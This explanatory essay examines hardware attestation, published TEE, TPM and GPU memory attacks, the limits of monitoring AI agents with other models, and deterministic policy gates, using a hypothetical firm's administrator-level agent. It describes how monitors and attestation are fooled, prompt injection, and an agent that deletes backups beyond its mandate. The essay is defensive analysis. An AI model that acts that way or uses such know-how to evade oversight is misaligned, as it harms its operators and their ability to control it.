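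Two years later, Daniel Moghimi and colleagues disclosed TPM-FAIL. Some TPMs took more or less time to sign a message depending on secret numbers used in the calculation, so an observer who timed enough signatures could compute the private key. The flaw affected Intel's firmware TPM and a separate chip from STMicroelectronics that had passed a formal security certification. In one test, the researchers recovered a server's key over a network in about five hours. Intel issued a firmware update and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version of its chip.

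*faulTPM* (2023), from the Technical University of Berlin, describes an attack on the firmware TPM inside AMD processors. According to AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, someone with specialised hardware can disturb the supply voltage to defeat the secure boot of the security processor that hosts the TPM. SoS-VO's *AMD TPM Exploit* reports that the parts cost about $200 and that an attacker who has the machine for several hours can gain full access to the TPM's secrets on Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips. Disk encryption that relies only on the TPM then fails, but encryption that also requires a strong password would still protect the disk. The weakness lies in how the silicon responds to unstable power, so a firmware update is unlikely to fix it completely.

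A locked room protects the firm's signing machine from faulTPM, which requires physical access, but not from a flaw like ROCA, which an attacker can exploit using only the public key that the firm gives out. If such a flaw were discovered, staff would have to update or replace the TPM, generate a new key in it and record the new public key on every laptop.

### AMD's signature checks

AMD's processors are supposed to load only microcode updates that AMD has signed, but Google's security researchers found that the check accepted forged ones. The check needed a collision-resistant hash, but AMD had used a function that is safe only while its key is secret, and the key was an example printed in a public standard. Malicious microcode could defeat the protection of confidential virtual machines. AMD rated the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, at 7.2 out of 10 and said that an attacker needed administrator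 rights on the machine. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* lists four affected generations of AMD's EPYC server processors, from Naples to Genoa. AMD released new microcode and, for some machines, new firmware for the security processor. Customers can confirm from a machine's attestation report that the fix is installed.

The report is reliable only while AMD's tie between signing keys and firmware versions holds. AMD makes that tie with a chain of hashes. In simplified form, firmware with security version v receives

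secret(v) = H applied 255 − v times to the chip's root secret.

Firmware at version 3 can hash its secret once to get the secret for version 2, but it can't compute the secret for version 4 because the hash is one-way. An attacker who exploits old firmware therefore gets only old keys, which a careful verifier rejects.

The chain fails if someone obtains the root secret. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted it using only software from EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation to offer SEV-SNP. They exploited an old flaw in the chip's start-up code and missing write protection on the fuses that store the secret. With the secret, they could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet written. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that AMD mitigated the start-up flaw in 2021 and that the exploit does not work on modern firmware. AMD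 told the researchers that an internal expert saw no need to act on the missing write protection, because the attack depends on the start-up flaw.

That answer is adequate for an owner who keeps a machine's firmware up to date and guards it against change, but it is weak for a remote verifier, who has to consider that the owner may be the attacker and may have reinstalled the old firmware. AMD built the chain of hashes for this situation. A cautious verifier should refuse Milan chips unless it knows who has controlled them.

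Other attacks from 2026 also require no physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can misdirect data inside an AMD processor while the security processor is setting up its protections. The set-up appears to succeed, but the hypervisor can then read and change confidential virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* (CVE-2026-40671) allows privileged software to recover a protected virtual machine's data from the processor's cache.

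These software flaws matter a great deal to the firm because its agent already has administrator's rights on the servers. To save the cost of a separate signing machine, staff might run the signing service in a confidential virtual machine on one of those servers. The agent, or an intruder who controlled the agent, would then have the access these attacks require.

### Devices on the memory bus

The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it over the memory bus to the memory modules. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can observe or interfere with that traffic. Researchers published four attacks that use interposers between September 2025 and September 2026. All four assume that the attacker also controls the server's ordinary software.

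| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | Physical access to the server's motherboard | Read and changed memory protected by Intel's SGX, and broke AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Stole an SGX attestation key and forged evidence with it |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Stole attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers |
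| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | One brief visit to fit the board | Made servers accept old memory contents as current, and overwrote a launch measurement |

SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM followed BadRAM, an attack on AMD's protections that needed only $10 of equipment. Battering RAM affects all systems with DDR4 memory, particularly confidential workloads in public clouds, according to The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, where several of its discoverers work, warned that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) cites Battering RAM and WireTap as evidence that cheap physical attacks can compromise confidential computing.

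WireTap only reads traffic on the bus, but that was enough to recover a signing key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the researchers then used forged evidence to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data confidential. The network sent them the secret from which it derives its keys.

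In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They note that earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The machines they took keys from had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest rating, so a customer who insisted on every available update would still have accepted reports forged with those keys. One forged report passed at that level even though its measurements were nonsensical.

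The same stolen key also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, although nobody had broken NVIDIA's own keys. The researchers presented genuine evidence from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from theirs, and ran an interface to a language model with no protection. This worked because a verifier relies on the processor's report to link a GPU to a particular machine, and the stolen key let the researchers forge that report. An AI provider could use the same deception to promise customers confidential processing while reading everything they typed.

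DDRop is a different sort of attack because it changes what the processor reads. When the processor writes new data, the interposer can drop the write, so the old data stays in memory and the processor later reads it back as current. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used this on Intel's TDX to replace the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. Intel's software then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data. The interposer's $159 cost covers parts at a quantity of ten and excludes the researchers' labour, but others can skip most of that labour because the researchers have published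 the board's design.

The forged launch measurement works only on a server that contains the interposer, which an inspector may find by opening the case. A key stolen with TEE.fail keeps working after the thief removes the equipment.

### Why the encryption allows this

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory deterministically. For a fixed key, the ciphertext depends only on the data and its address:

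ciphertext = E(key, address, data).

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the bus twice. WireTap and TEE.fail relied on this repetition, which lets an observer who can't decrypt anything piece together a secret by matching repeated ciphertexts to known values.

The formula also contains nothing that changes with time, so the processor can't distinguish an old ciphertext from a new one. The encryption therefore doesn't guarantee freshness, which a genuine but outdated order also lacks. Suppose the firm kept the agent's permissions in encrypted memory and the staff withdrew some of them on Monday morning. If the write recording that change never reached memory, the server would read back the weekend's wider permissions, correctly encrypted but out of date.

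Chip designers know how to prevent both problems. The processor can keep a counter for each block of memory, raise it at every write and include it in the encryption, so that the ciphertext never repeats. It must also protect the counters, or an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data. The usual protection is a tree of check values whose top stays inside the processor. Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, had this kind of protection.

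The large memory of servers is a problem because the tree grows with the amount of memory it protects. With 64-byte blocks, 512 MB is about 8 million blocks, and a tree in which each node covers eight others needs 8 levels. A terabyte is about 17 billion blocks and needs 12 levels. Reading one block can require reading a value from every level, although processors cache recently used values to reduce this. Storing an 8-byte check value for each block would also take 128 GB per terabyte of data, not including the tree.

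Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the stronger scheme to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A large AI model would not fit in 512 MB, since its weights alone can fill several hundred gigabytes. In a University of Lübeck dissertation, Wilke describes deterministic encryption without integrity or freshness as a trend across SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in processors already sold, so those processors will keep this weakness.

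### Who holds the machine

The manufacturers do not regard the interposer attacks as flaws in their products. Intel (2025) says that it stated the limits of this encryption in 2021, and that the encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no integrity or replay protection. Intel therefore assigned no vulnerability number to Battering RAM or WireTap, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position a month later. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. In late 2025, however, AMD repaired another flaw that it considered outside its threat model, as its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records.

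A manufacturer can fairly say in advance what a product doesn't protect against. Whether the exclusion matters depends on who can access the machine.

A cloud provider's technicians have physical access to the machines its customers use. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the provider. The Ritual essay, however, describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres and says Amazon and Microsoft run comparable ones. A stranger has little hope of fitting an interposer there, and an employee would run a high risk of discovery. The essay treats a government order to the provider as a more serious threat, since it would be quieter than a break-in and the customer might never learn of it. Confidential computing is still useful for most customers, but it protects them mainly from other tenants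 and from intruders in the provider's software. Their protection from the provider itself depends largely on its guards, procedures and reputation.

A regulator that wants to check an AI developer is in a much worse position. Suppose the developer agrees to run approved monitoring software on its training servers and offers attestation as proof. The developer owns the building, employs the technicians, can spend months on an attack and may have a strong motive to cheat. The $159 is also a tiny fraction of the price of an AI server. Attestation would still catch honest mistakes and some intruders, but it would be poor evidence that the developer hadn't cheated, because the manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks by whoever controls the hardware.

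Inspections would help only if they started early enough. If the developer had already extracted a key, the inspectors would find an ordinary server with nothing attached. They would need to watch the machine from delivery, or have it generate a new identity under supervision and seal the case afterwards. For some work, the regulator could avoid relying on attestation by having several independent operators run the same computation and comparing the results. The Ritual essay notes that one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. Adding operators makes secrets less safe, however, because any operator that holds a secret could leak it.

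Blockchain networks have faced a problem similar to the regulator's, because many let strangers join with their own hardware if it passed attestation. According to the essay, every network that published a response to the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks had already restricted membership or began to do so afterward.

The firm keeps its machines in its own building, so it comes closest to the case the manufacturers had in mind. The agent can't fit a circuit board itself, but it may order spare parts and schedule technicians' visits as part of running the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering during delivery among the ways an interposer could get into a machine. A person should therefore buy the signing machine's parts, receive them and be present when anyone opens the case.

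### Stronger integrity and proof of custody

Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have an optional mode that stores a 28-bit check value with each block of memory. Intel recommends this mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. A random alteration has about one chance in 270 million of passing the check. Intel saves memory by storing the value in bits that memory modules normally use to correct errors, which leaves fewer bits for error correction.

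The mode stops part of DDRop. An attacker can no longer corrupt another customer's virtual machine, because that machine's memory uses a different key. But the check value contains no counter, so old data with its old check value still passes. The attacker can still forge the launch measurement of their own virtual machine, which is enough to deceive a remote verifier. Complete protection would also require freshness, which would bring back the overhead that led manufacturers to drop it. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building physical protection into its silicon, but apparently in its Versal programmable chips and not in its server processors.

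Verifiers can ask for proof that a trustworthy organisation holds the machine. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation provides this proof by signing the identifiers of its processors. An attacker who extracts an attestation key from their own server still fails the check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a chip whose identifier the organisation never signed. Sakurai has the organisation sign the chip's identifier rather than its attestation key because the key changes with each security update, and the organisation would have to issue a new certificate each time.

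If the organisation discovers a machine was compromised, it can withdraw the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Older proposals tie the confidential virtual machine to a TPM in the same server. A TPM quote takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds, compared with a few milliseconds for TEE Anchor. These proposals also add the TPM's weaknesses, such as those behind TPM-FAIL.

The Ritual essay finds that Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro system supply evidence signed by the provider, although Nitro does not encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's designs do. At the time of the essay, Google did not sign such evidence for its TDX and SEV-SNP machines, so the author could have run Google's published firmware on a server in a basement and produced evidence that looked the same as Google's. Google was reportedly working on a remedy. Intel now supplies tools that let any operator issue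 an ownership certificate for its own Intel processors.

A verifier can also reduce its dependence on any one key by requiring evidence from two independent roots of trust, as Apple does.

Proof of custody still requires trusting the organisation that signs it. TEE Anchor's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, including dishonest employees and anyone who tampered with the hardware before delivery. This exclusion adds no risk for a cloud customer who already relies on the provider to guard the machines. But a certificate signed by the developer would be worthless to the regulator, because the developer might have fitted the interposer. Someone else would have to sign, such as an independent data centre that houses the servers, or inspectors who have visited the machines and control who can open them.

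## What a hash of a model does and does not tell you

Suppose the firm's chips are genuine, nobody has stolen their keys, and a trustworthy organisation guards the building. A fresh attestation report then shows that a server has loaded the model whose weights the staff approved. This helps the staff control which model runs, because an intruder can't substitute another file unnoticed. It also links the loaded model to its test results, which apply only to one exact set of weights. But the report doesn't show what the agent will do next.

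### Two agents with the same weights

Two servers could run agents on identical weights and pass attestation with the same measurements. Both agents could then receive the same alert that the disk is 98% full.

One agent has instructions to ask a person before deleting anything, and its only tools restart programs and send messages. It messages the engineer on call. The other has instructions to keep a tenth of the disk free, a tool that deletes files, and a note in its memory from last month saying that an engineer called the backup folder obsolete. The engineer was talking about a different server, but the agent deletes the backups.

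Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, define an agent in a way that shows where the two differ. An agent is a pair, a core (the language model) and a set of tools. In simplified form, each step is

(text, tool calls) = Core(transcript),

where the transcript holds the instructions and everything the agent has read and done so far. A hash of the weights identifies the core, but the two agents have different transcripts and different tools. Even the same transcript can lead to different actions, because the software usually chooses each word partly at random.

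A model is like an interpreter, a program that runs scripts in a language such as Python. Knowing exactly which interpreter is installed does little to help predict what a script will do. An agent's script is ordinary language, and parts of it can come from strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to web pages that load extra code as they run. Browsers track which site each piece of code came from and confine it accordingly, but agents generally have no reliable equivalent. The firm also cannot simply forbid its agent to take instructions from what it reads, because the agent learns to use tools by reading their documentation.

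The firm can extend its measurements to the agent's instructions and list of tools. Grigor and colleagues put these in an "Agent Identity Document", which others can use to check the agent's outputs. These measurements would have distinguished the two agents before the alert arrived. Memory and incoming messages are harder to verify because they change constantly. The firm could record a hash of every alert the agent reads, but a verifier would have no expected value to compare it with.

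A different hash does not imply different behaviour. Converting the weights to a more compact number format changes the hash completely, but the model may answer almost as before. But changing even a single bit can ruin a model.

### One flipped bit

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. If a program reads one row of cells rapidly enough, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip their bits, even though the program has no permission to write to them. This effect is called Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used it on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, to alter the weights of five image classifiers. One flipped bit was enough to cut a classifier's accuracy by 56% to 80%.

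One bit can have such a large effect because of the number format. The classifiers stored each weight in 16 bits, five of them for the exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which is far larger than everything added to it.

As in Eclypsium's demonstration, the file on disk keeps its correct hash. But the Rowhammer attacker only needs to run a program on the same GPU, without administrator rights.

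The 2025 attack worked only with error correction switched off. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers offered affected GPUs with it off by default. NVIDIA advised switching it on, which stopped the attacks known at the time. The correction code repairs one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detects two, but three can go undetected or cause the code to change the block to a wrong value.

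In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation models with error correction off. These included 387 double flips, which the error-correcting code could have detected but not repaired, and two triple flips, which it would have missed. With error correction on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour on average. They also showed that an ordinary program could gain administrator-level control, which would let an attacker edit weights without Rowhammer.

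According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, neither NVIDIA nor the researchers saw bit flips in high-bandwidth memory, the type used in most AI servers, though it is unclear whether the takeover could work on the A100 server GPU. NVIDIA recommends combining error correction with memory isolation, monitoring error counts and restricting untrusted programs. A complete fix needs new hardware.

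The firm's agent already has administrator's rights, so it doesn't need these attacks. They matter to the firm if it shares rented GPUs with strangers or runs downloaded code on its own GPUs.

### A monitor that is right 99% of the time

Since the agent's actions can't be predicted from a hash, the firm might have another model review each action before it happens. If the servers act on the reviewing model's approval, that model becomes part of the trusted computing base (TCB). Christodorescu and colleagues object that the TCB is then probabilistic and opaque. They contrast it with the no-execute bit, a processor feature that reliably prevents the contents of marked memory regions from running as code, and ask readers to imagine building a defence on a bit that worked only most of the time.

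Their imagined checker's failure to stop 1% of unauthorised attempts is only part of the objection. People have proved properties of seL4, but nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. A language model also computes with continuous quantities, so attackers can use optimisation methods to search for inputs that look harmless but still get through.

The obvious reply is to add a second monitor. The chance that both miss an attack is

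P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

If monitors A and B each miss 1% of cases and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a given case is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if both descend from the same base model and B misses half of what A misses, the chance is one in 200, only twice as good as with one monitor.

The response to a refusal may matter more than the number of monitors. The 63% chance of a success within a hundred attempts assumes that the agent is allowed to keep trying. If the first refusal suspends the agent until a person has investigated, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting anything through. But false alarms would also suspend the agent. If it takes 5,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly refuses one in 1,000, it would be suspended about five times a day, and the firm's staff would soon be tempted to restart it without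 investigating.

An attacker with a copy of the monitors can avoid all this by searching in private and submitting only an input that already defeats them. So the argument does count against relying on any number of models as the last barrier. Monitors are still useful, because most of what goes wrong is ordinary error that nobody has optimised to escape detection. The argument also has little force against combining layers of different kinds. If a fixed rule prevents the agent from deleting backups, an attacker who fools the monitor still can't get them deleted by the agent.

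Christodorescu and colleagues give SkillFence as an example of such a mixture. It corrects a voice assistant's misunderstandings using plain facts, such as which apps a person has installed. The researchers suspect that a provable defence cannot rest on a probabilistic trusted computing base (TCB).

### Small enough to verify, or able to judge

A last barrier that people can verify and that also has good judgement would be even better, but there is an argument that they can't have both.

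1. People can verify a component only if they can state exactly what it should do and the component is small enough to check against that statement.
2. Judging open-ended actions requires an understanding of language, circumstances and likely consequences.
3. Only people and large models have that understanding.
4. Nobody can state exactly what a large model should do in every situation, still less prove that it will.
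5. Therefore a verified component cannot judge open-ended actions. It can enforce only rules that people can state exactly.

Premise 4 is likely to hold even though AI has quickly reduced the labour of proving things, because a better prover doesn't help when there is no specification to prove.

Premise 2 is easier to exaggerate. "Be careful with the backups" needs judgement, but it can be replaced with an exact rule that needs none, such as "never delete a backup less than 30 days old". That rule would have prevented the disaster at two in the morning if the backups were recent. There are good tools for writing such rules, such as Cedar, AWS's language for stating who may do what. According to Lean's website, AWS has formally verified it. The exact rule will sometimes be wrong, for instance when the law requires the firm to erase personal data in a new backup today. The staff can accept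 that and handle the exception themselves.

Another problem with rules for a general-purpose agent is that nobody knows them in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a service for managing software projects). The right policy lets the agent open that issue, write in its comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent still needs to read it but no longer needs to write. The rules for each task are exact once written, but if a model derives them from the request, the verified component is enforcing that model's judgement.

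### A proof that nobody could read

Proof checking looks like a counterexample. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof, 17 million lines long in Lean, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, although nobody had read it through. Comparatively simple programs had settled whether a far more capable system had solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

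Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes. The checker con-leche accepted it in a little over three minutes and another, nanoda, in 28 minutes, each on a large server. The statement they checked takes one line: apart from known exceptions, every point where Riemann's zeta function is zero has a real part of 1/2.

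Checking a proof in Lean takes no insight, even if finding it took a great deal, because the prover has to spell out every step and each step either follows from fixed rules or doesn't. People used their judgement earlier, when experts in number theory agreed that the one-line definition in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, matched what Riemann meant. After that, nothing outside the file affected whether a proof was valid. A valid proof also stays valid, whereas deleting a folder may be sensible one day and ruinous a few days later.

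Refusing a proof also does very little harm. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker declined this one because it used a construction they did not support, so Sutherland ran a newer version. By contrast, a component that refused every server command it didn't recognise would leave crashed services down all night.

Proof checking refutes the claim that small components can check only simple things, but that claim is stronger than the argument's conclusion. A rule that people can state exactly may be extremely hard to satisfy. The checker still checked only whether the steps followed.

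Even so, checkers have been wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the small trusted part of Lean that checks every proof, accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had omitted a check on one kind of definition. A week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. The file exploited both bugs at once, and a single input could defeat layered monitors in the same way. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

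Some people suggested restricting the features through which the false proof had reached the kernel. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, rejected this because the kernel's safety can't depend on an untrusted component not sending it bad input. Likewise, a server's safety can't depend on the agent not sending it a dangerous command.

People disagree about how much a second checker adds. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. These were deliberate searches for bugs, but an attacker would also search for them.

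Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a worry that an AI agent asked to prove a theorem might exploit a bug in the proof checker instead. He hasn't seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to. His response was con-leche, a proof checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Anthropic's Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent and that the compiler and supporting code have no relevant bugs. To reduce the risk from such bugs, Breitner also produced a version in Rust, since two unrelated compilers are unlikely to share the same bug.

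### Why most actions have no theorem

Agreeing on a statement can be difficult even in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean because the numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. Another statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. Agreeing on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier because it was short and experts had vetted it years before.

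There is also a theoretical limit. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. The theorem concerns arbitrary texts, so experts can still agree on what a particular sentence means. But the firm's instructions are much vaguer than mathematical prose. "Restart the service unless that would hurt customers" depends on who is using the service, what counts as hurting them and what happens in the following hour, and much of that information isn't on the server.

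The firm can still require formal proof of some properties. For example, it could require the agent to attach to each new program a machine-checked proof that the program never opens a connection to an outside address. George Necula proposed this arrangement, called proof-carrying code, in 1997. The agent does the harder job of finding the proof, and a small checker verifies it before the program is allowed to run. Someone still has to decide that outside connections are the risk to rule out.

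### Attesting more than identity

Researchers have tried to make attestation cover what a system does as well as what it is. In 2004 Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed property-based attestation, in which a trusted party examines a configuration and signs a certificate linking its hash to a property, such as keeping programs isolated from one another. The verifier then checks for the property instead of comparing hashes, so a software update need not cause a false alarm, and the machine need not reveal exactly which software it runs. The scheme requires an evaluation of every new version and a way to withdraw certificates that turn out to be mistaken. The certificate could rest on a proof for seL4, but a certificate that a language model "never deletes data without good reason" would rest on the signer's opinion.

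An audit inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) links a model's hash to a test result rather than an opinion. The developer supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the questions, and neither has to show theirs to the other. The TEE runs an agreed test program and signs a statement containing the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score. Anyone who later sees the same weights attested on a server knows that the score belongs to that model.

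The score is still only an estimate from a sample of trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a model that passes 3,000 trials without a failure probably fails less than once in 1,000. For an agent taking 5,000 actions a day, that still allows almost five failures daily. The estimate also holds only for situations like those in the test, and attackers choose other ones. This approach also requires running the whole test on protected hardware. If the developer owns that hardware, the auditor has the same problem as the regulator, because the developer may have extracted the hardware's attestation key.

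Other methods provide evidence that a given model produced a given output. A cryptographic proof of computation lets a verifier confirm a result without repeating the work, and can keep the weights secret. Larger models take more computation to prove, because the proof has to cover the model's arithmetic. A conventional model with 100 billion weights performs about 100 billion multiplications for each word or part of a word.

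For models that run at an outside provider, Grigor and colleagues prefer "web proofs", in which a third party vouches for the encrypted exchange with the provider. The overhead then depends on the length of the exchange instead of the size of the model, and is usually less than three times that of a direct call. A web proof shows what the provider's service returned, but not that the provider ran the model it promised, which Grigor and colleagues assume. The agent's operator can also withhold outputs they dislike.

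With proofs like these, the firm's servers could reject commands that an intruder had typed in the agent's name. But if the approved model read a malicious web page and then issued a command to delete the backups, the servers would accept it, because the proof for that command would be valid.

The software that checks the proofs is also part of the TCB. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe a flaw their AI auditor found in OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. A dishonest prover could get a false cryptographic equation accepted, so any program that relied on that check could yield a valid proof of a wrong result. The flaw was in a supporting library, not the proving system itself, and OpenVM's developers fixed it in version 1.6.0.

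## Checking every action outside the model

The approved model can issue a disastrous command, such as one to delete the backups, with valid proof of its origin. The servers therefore need a way to refuse such a command regardless of its source. The usual proposal is to apply Anderson's reference monitor to AI agents. The model only proposes actions, and a separate program permits or refuses each one according to fixed rules. That program is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. If no action can take effect without its permission, the system has complete mediation.

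### Why training or a second model is not enough

A language model receives its instructions, the user's request and the web pages it reads as one stream of text. Markers in the stream show which part is which, but they are text too, so an attacker can imitate them. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, contrast this with a processor, which checks a separately stored permission before running bytes in memory as a program. Those bytes can't change the permission. A model has no such permission to check, so even a perfectly aligned model could mistake an attacker's instructions for its operator's and follow them.

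They state as a theorem that if a system tells commands from data only by their content, some input will fool it with non-zero probability. The proof is a sketch that nearly assumes its conclusion. Even if the theorem is true, the probability may be tiny, so the theorem doesn't show that trained refusals work badly.

A second model that judges the first one's actions usually reads much of the same text, so the same tricks may work on it. The firm can keep it out of the trusted computing base (TCB) by allowing it to refuse actions but never to permit them:

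an action runs only if the rules permit it and the second model does not object.

An attacker who fools the second model then cannot do anything the rules forbid. The firm still has to put up with the second model's false alarms.

### A request to delete backups

Suppose the agent is clearing a full disk on server 12 on a Friday night. It asks for the right to delete backups there until Sunday evening. That would widen its permissions, which is one of the three powers the staff have kept. Two small programs stand between the agent and the servers. The gate makes the decisions, and the executor holds the servers' passwords and carries out whatever the gate permits. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, traces a request through a prototype of this kind. In the firm's version, which adds the signing service, the steps would be:

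1. **Proposal.** The agent sends the gate a request that names the action, the target and the end time. It has no passwords for the servers, so it can't act directly.
2. **Fixed form.** The gate rewrites the request as a fixed list of fields in a fixed order and computes its hash. In Fatmi's example, three differently formatted requests to send the same email produce identical bytes. An agent therefore can't get a different answer by reformatting a request that the gate has refused.
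3. **Policy check.** The gate computes decision = policy(action, context), where the context includes the agent's identity and the state of the server. The decision is to permit, refuse or ask a person. The gate refuses anything that no rule covers.
4. **Human signature.** Wider permissions always need a person. The signing service shows the fixed form to a manager, who may or may not understand it, and signs its hash together with a serial number and an expiry time. For a routine restart, the gate skips this step and signs a permit itself.
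5. **Execution.** The executor hashes the action it is about to carry out and compares the result with the signed hash. A permit for server 12 therefore doesn't work on server 13.
6. **Log entry.** The gate records the request, the version of the policy and the decision. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old record breaks the chain.

Fatmi's prototype took a median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary workstation. Fatmi tried 10,000 times to call a tool directly and 10,000 times to reuse a permit for a different action, and the executor rejected every attempt. Because Fatmi developed both the program and the tests, the results are better evidence that the mechanism works as intended than that it would resist an inventive attacker. Fatmi also leaves open whether a permitted action is a good idea.

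Staff can also stop the agent by setting the gate to refuse every action. This is better than ordering the agent to stop because it doesn't depend on the agent receiving or obeying the order. If the gate crashes, the executor receives no permits, so the agent can't start anything new. But a program the executor has already started will keep running until someone stops it.

### Four designs

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the emails or web pages involved. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads that untrusted material but has no tools. It can supply a value, such as an address found in an email, but it can't add a step to the plan. An interpreter then runs the plan, labels each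 value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks each tool call against a policy before making it.

If the firm's agent worked this way, a malicious file name on server 12 couldn't add a deletion to a plan for compressing log files. But if the planning model wrote a plan to delete the backups, only the policies could stop it. CaMeL mainly defends against hostile text and gives less protection against a badly behaved planner.

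In Trinity, Bhattarai and Vu's own design, the model chooses from a finite list of actions, and a policy engine decides whether to allow each one. The system also labels data as untrusted, internal or confidential, and blocks transfers that would leak it. Their guarantee covers only authorisation, so a person or agent with permission to send emails can still send a harmful one.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. An orchestrator checks each call an agent makes to a tool or another agent. Its rules can restrict the tools and their inputs, limit the number of calls or require the user's approval. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program for personal computers that checks agents' reported actions against their permissions and keeps a log that others can verify.

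| Design | Inside the TCB | What it is meant to guarantee | Built? | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Interpreter, policies and, for the choice of steps, the planning model | Untrusted text can't add steps to a plan | Yes | 81.7 seconds per task instead of 6.3 in one test |
| Trinity | Request parser, policy engine, data labels, tool adapters, log | No forbidden action through a tool that the gate controls | No | Target of under 50 ms per decision |
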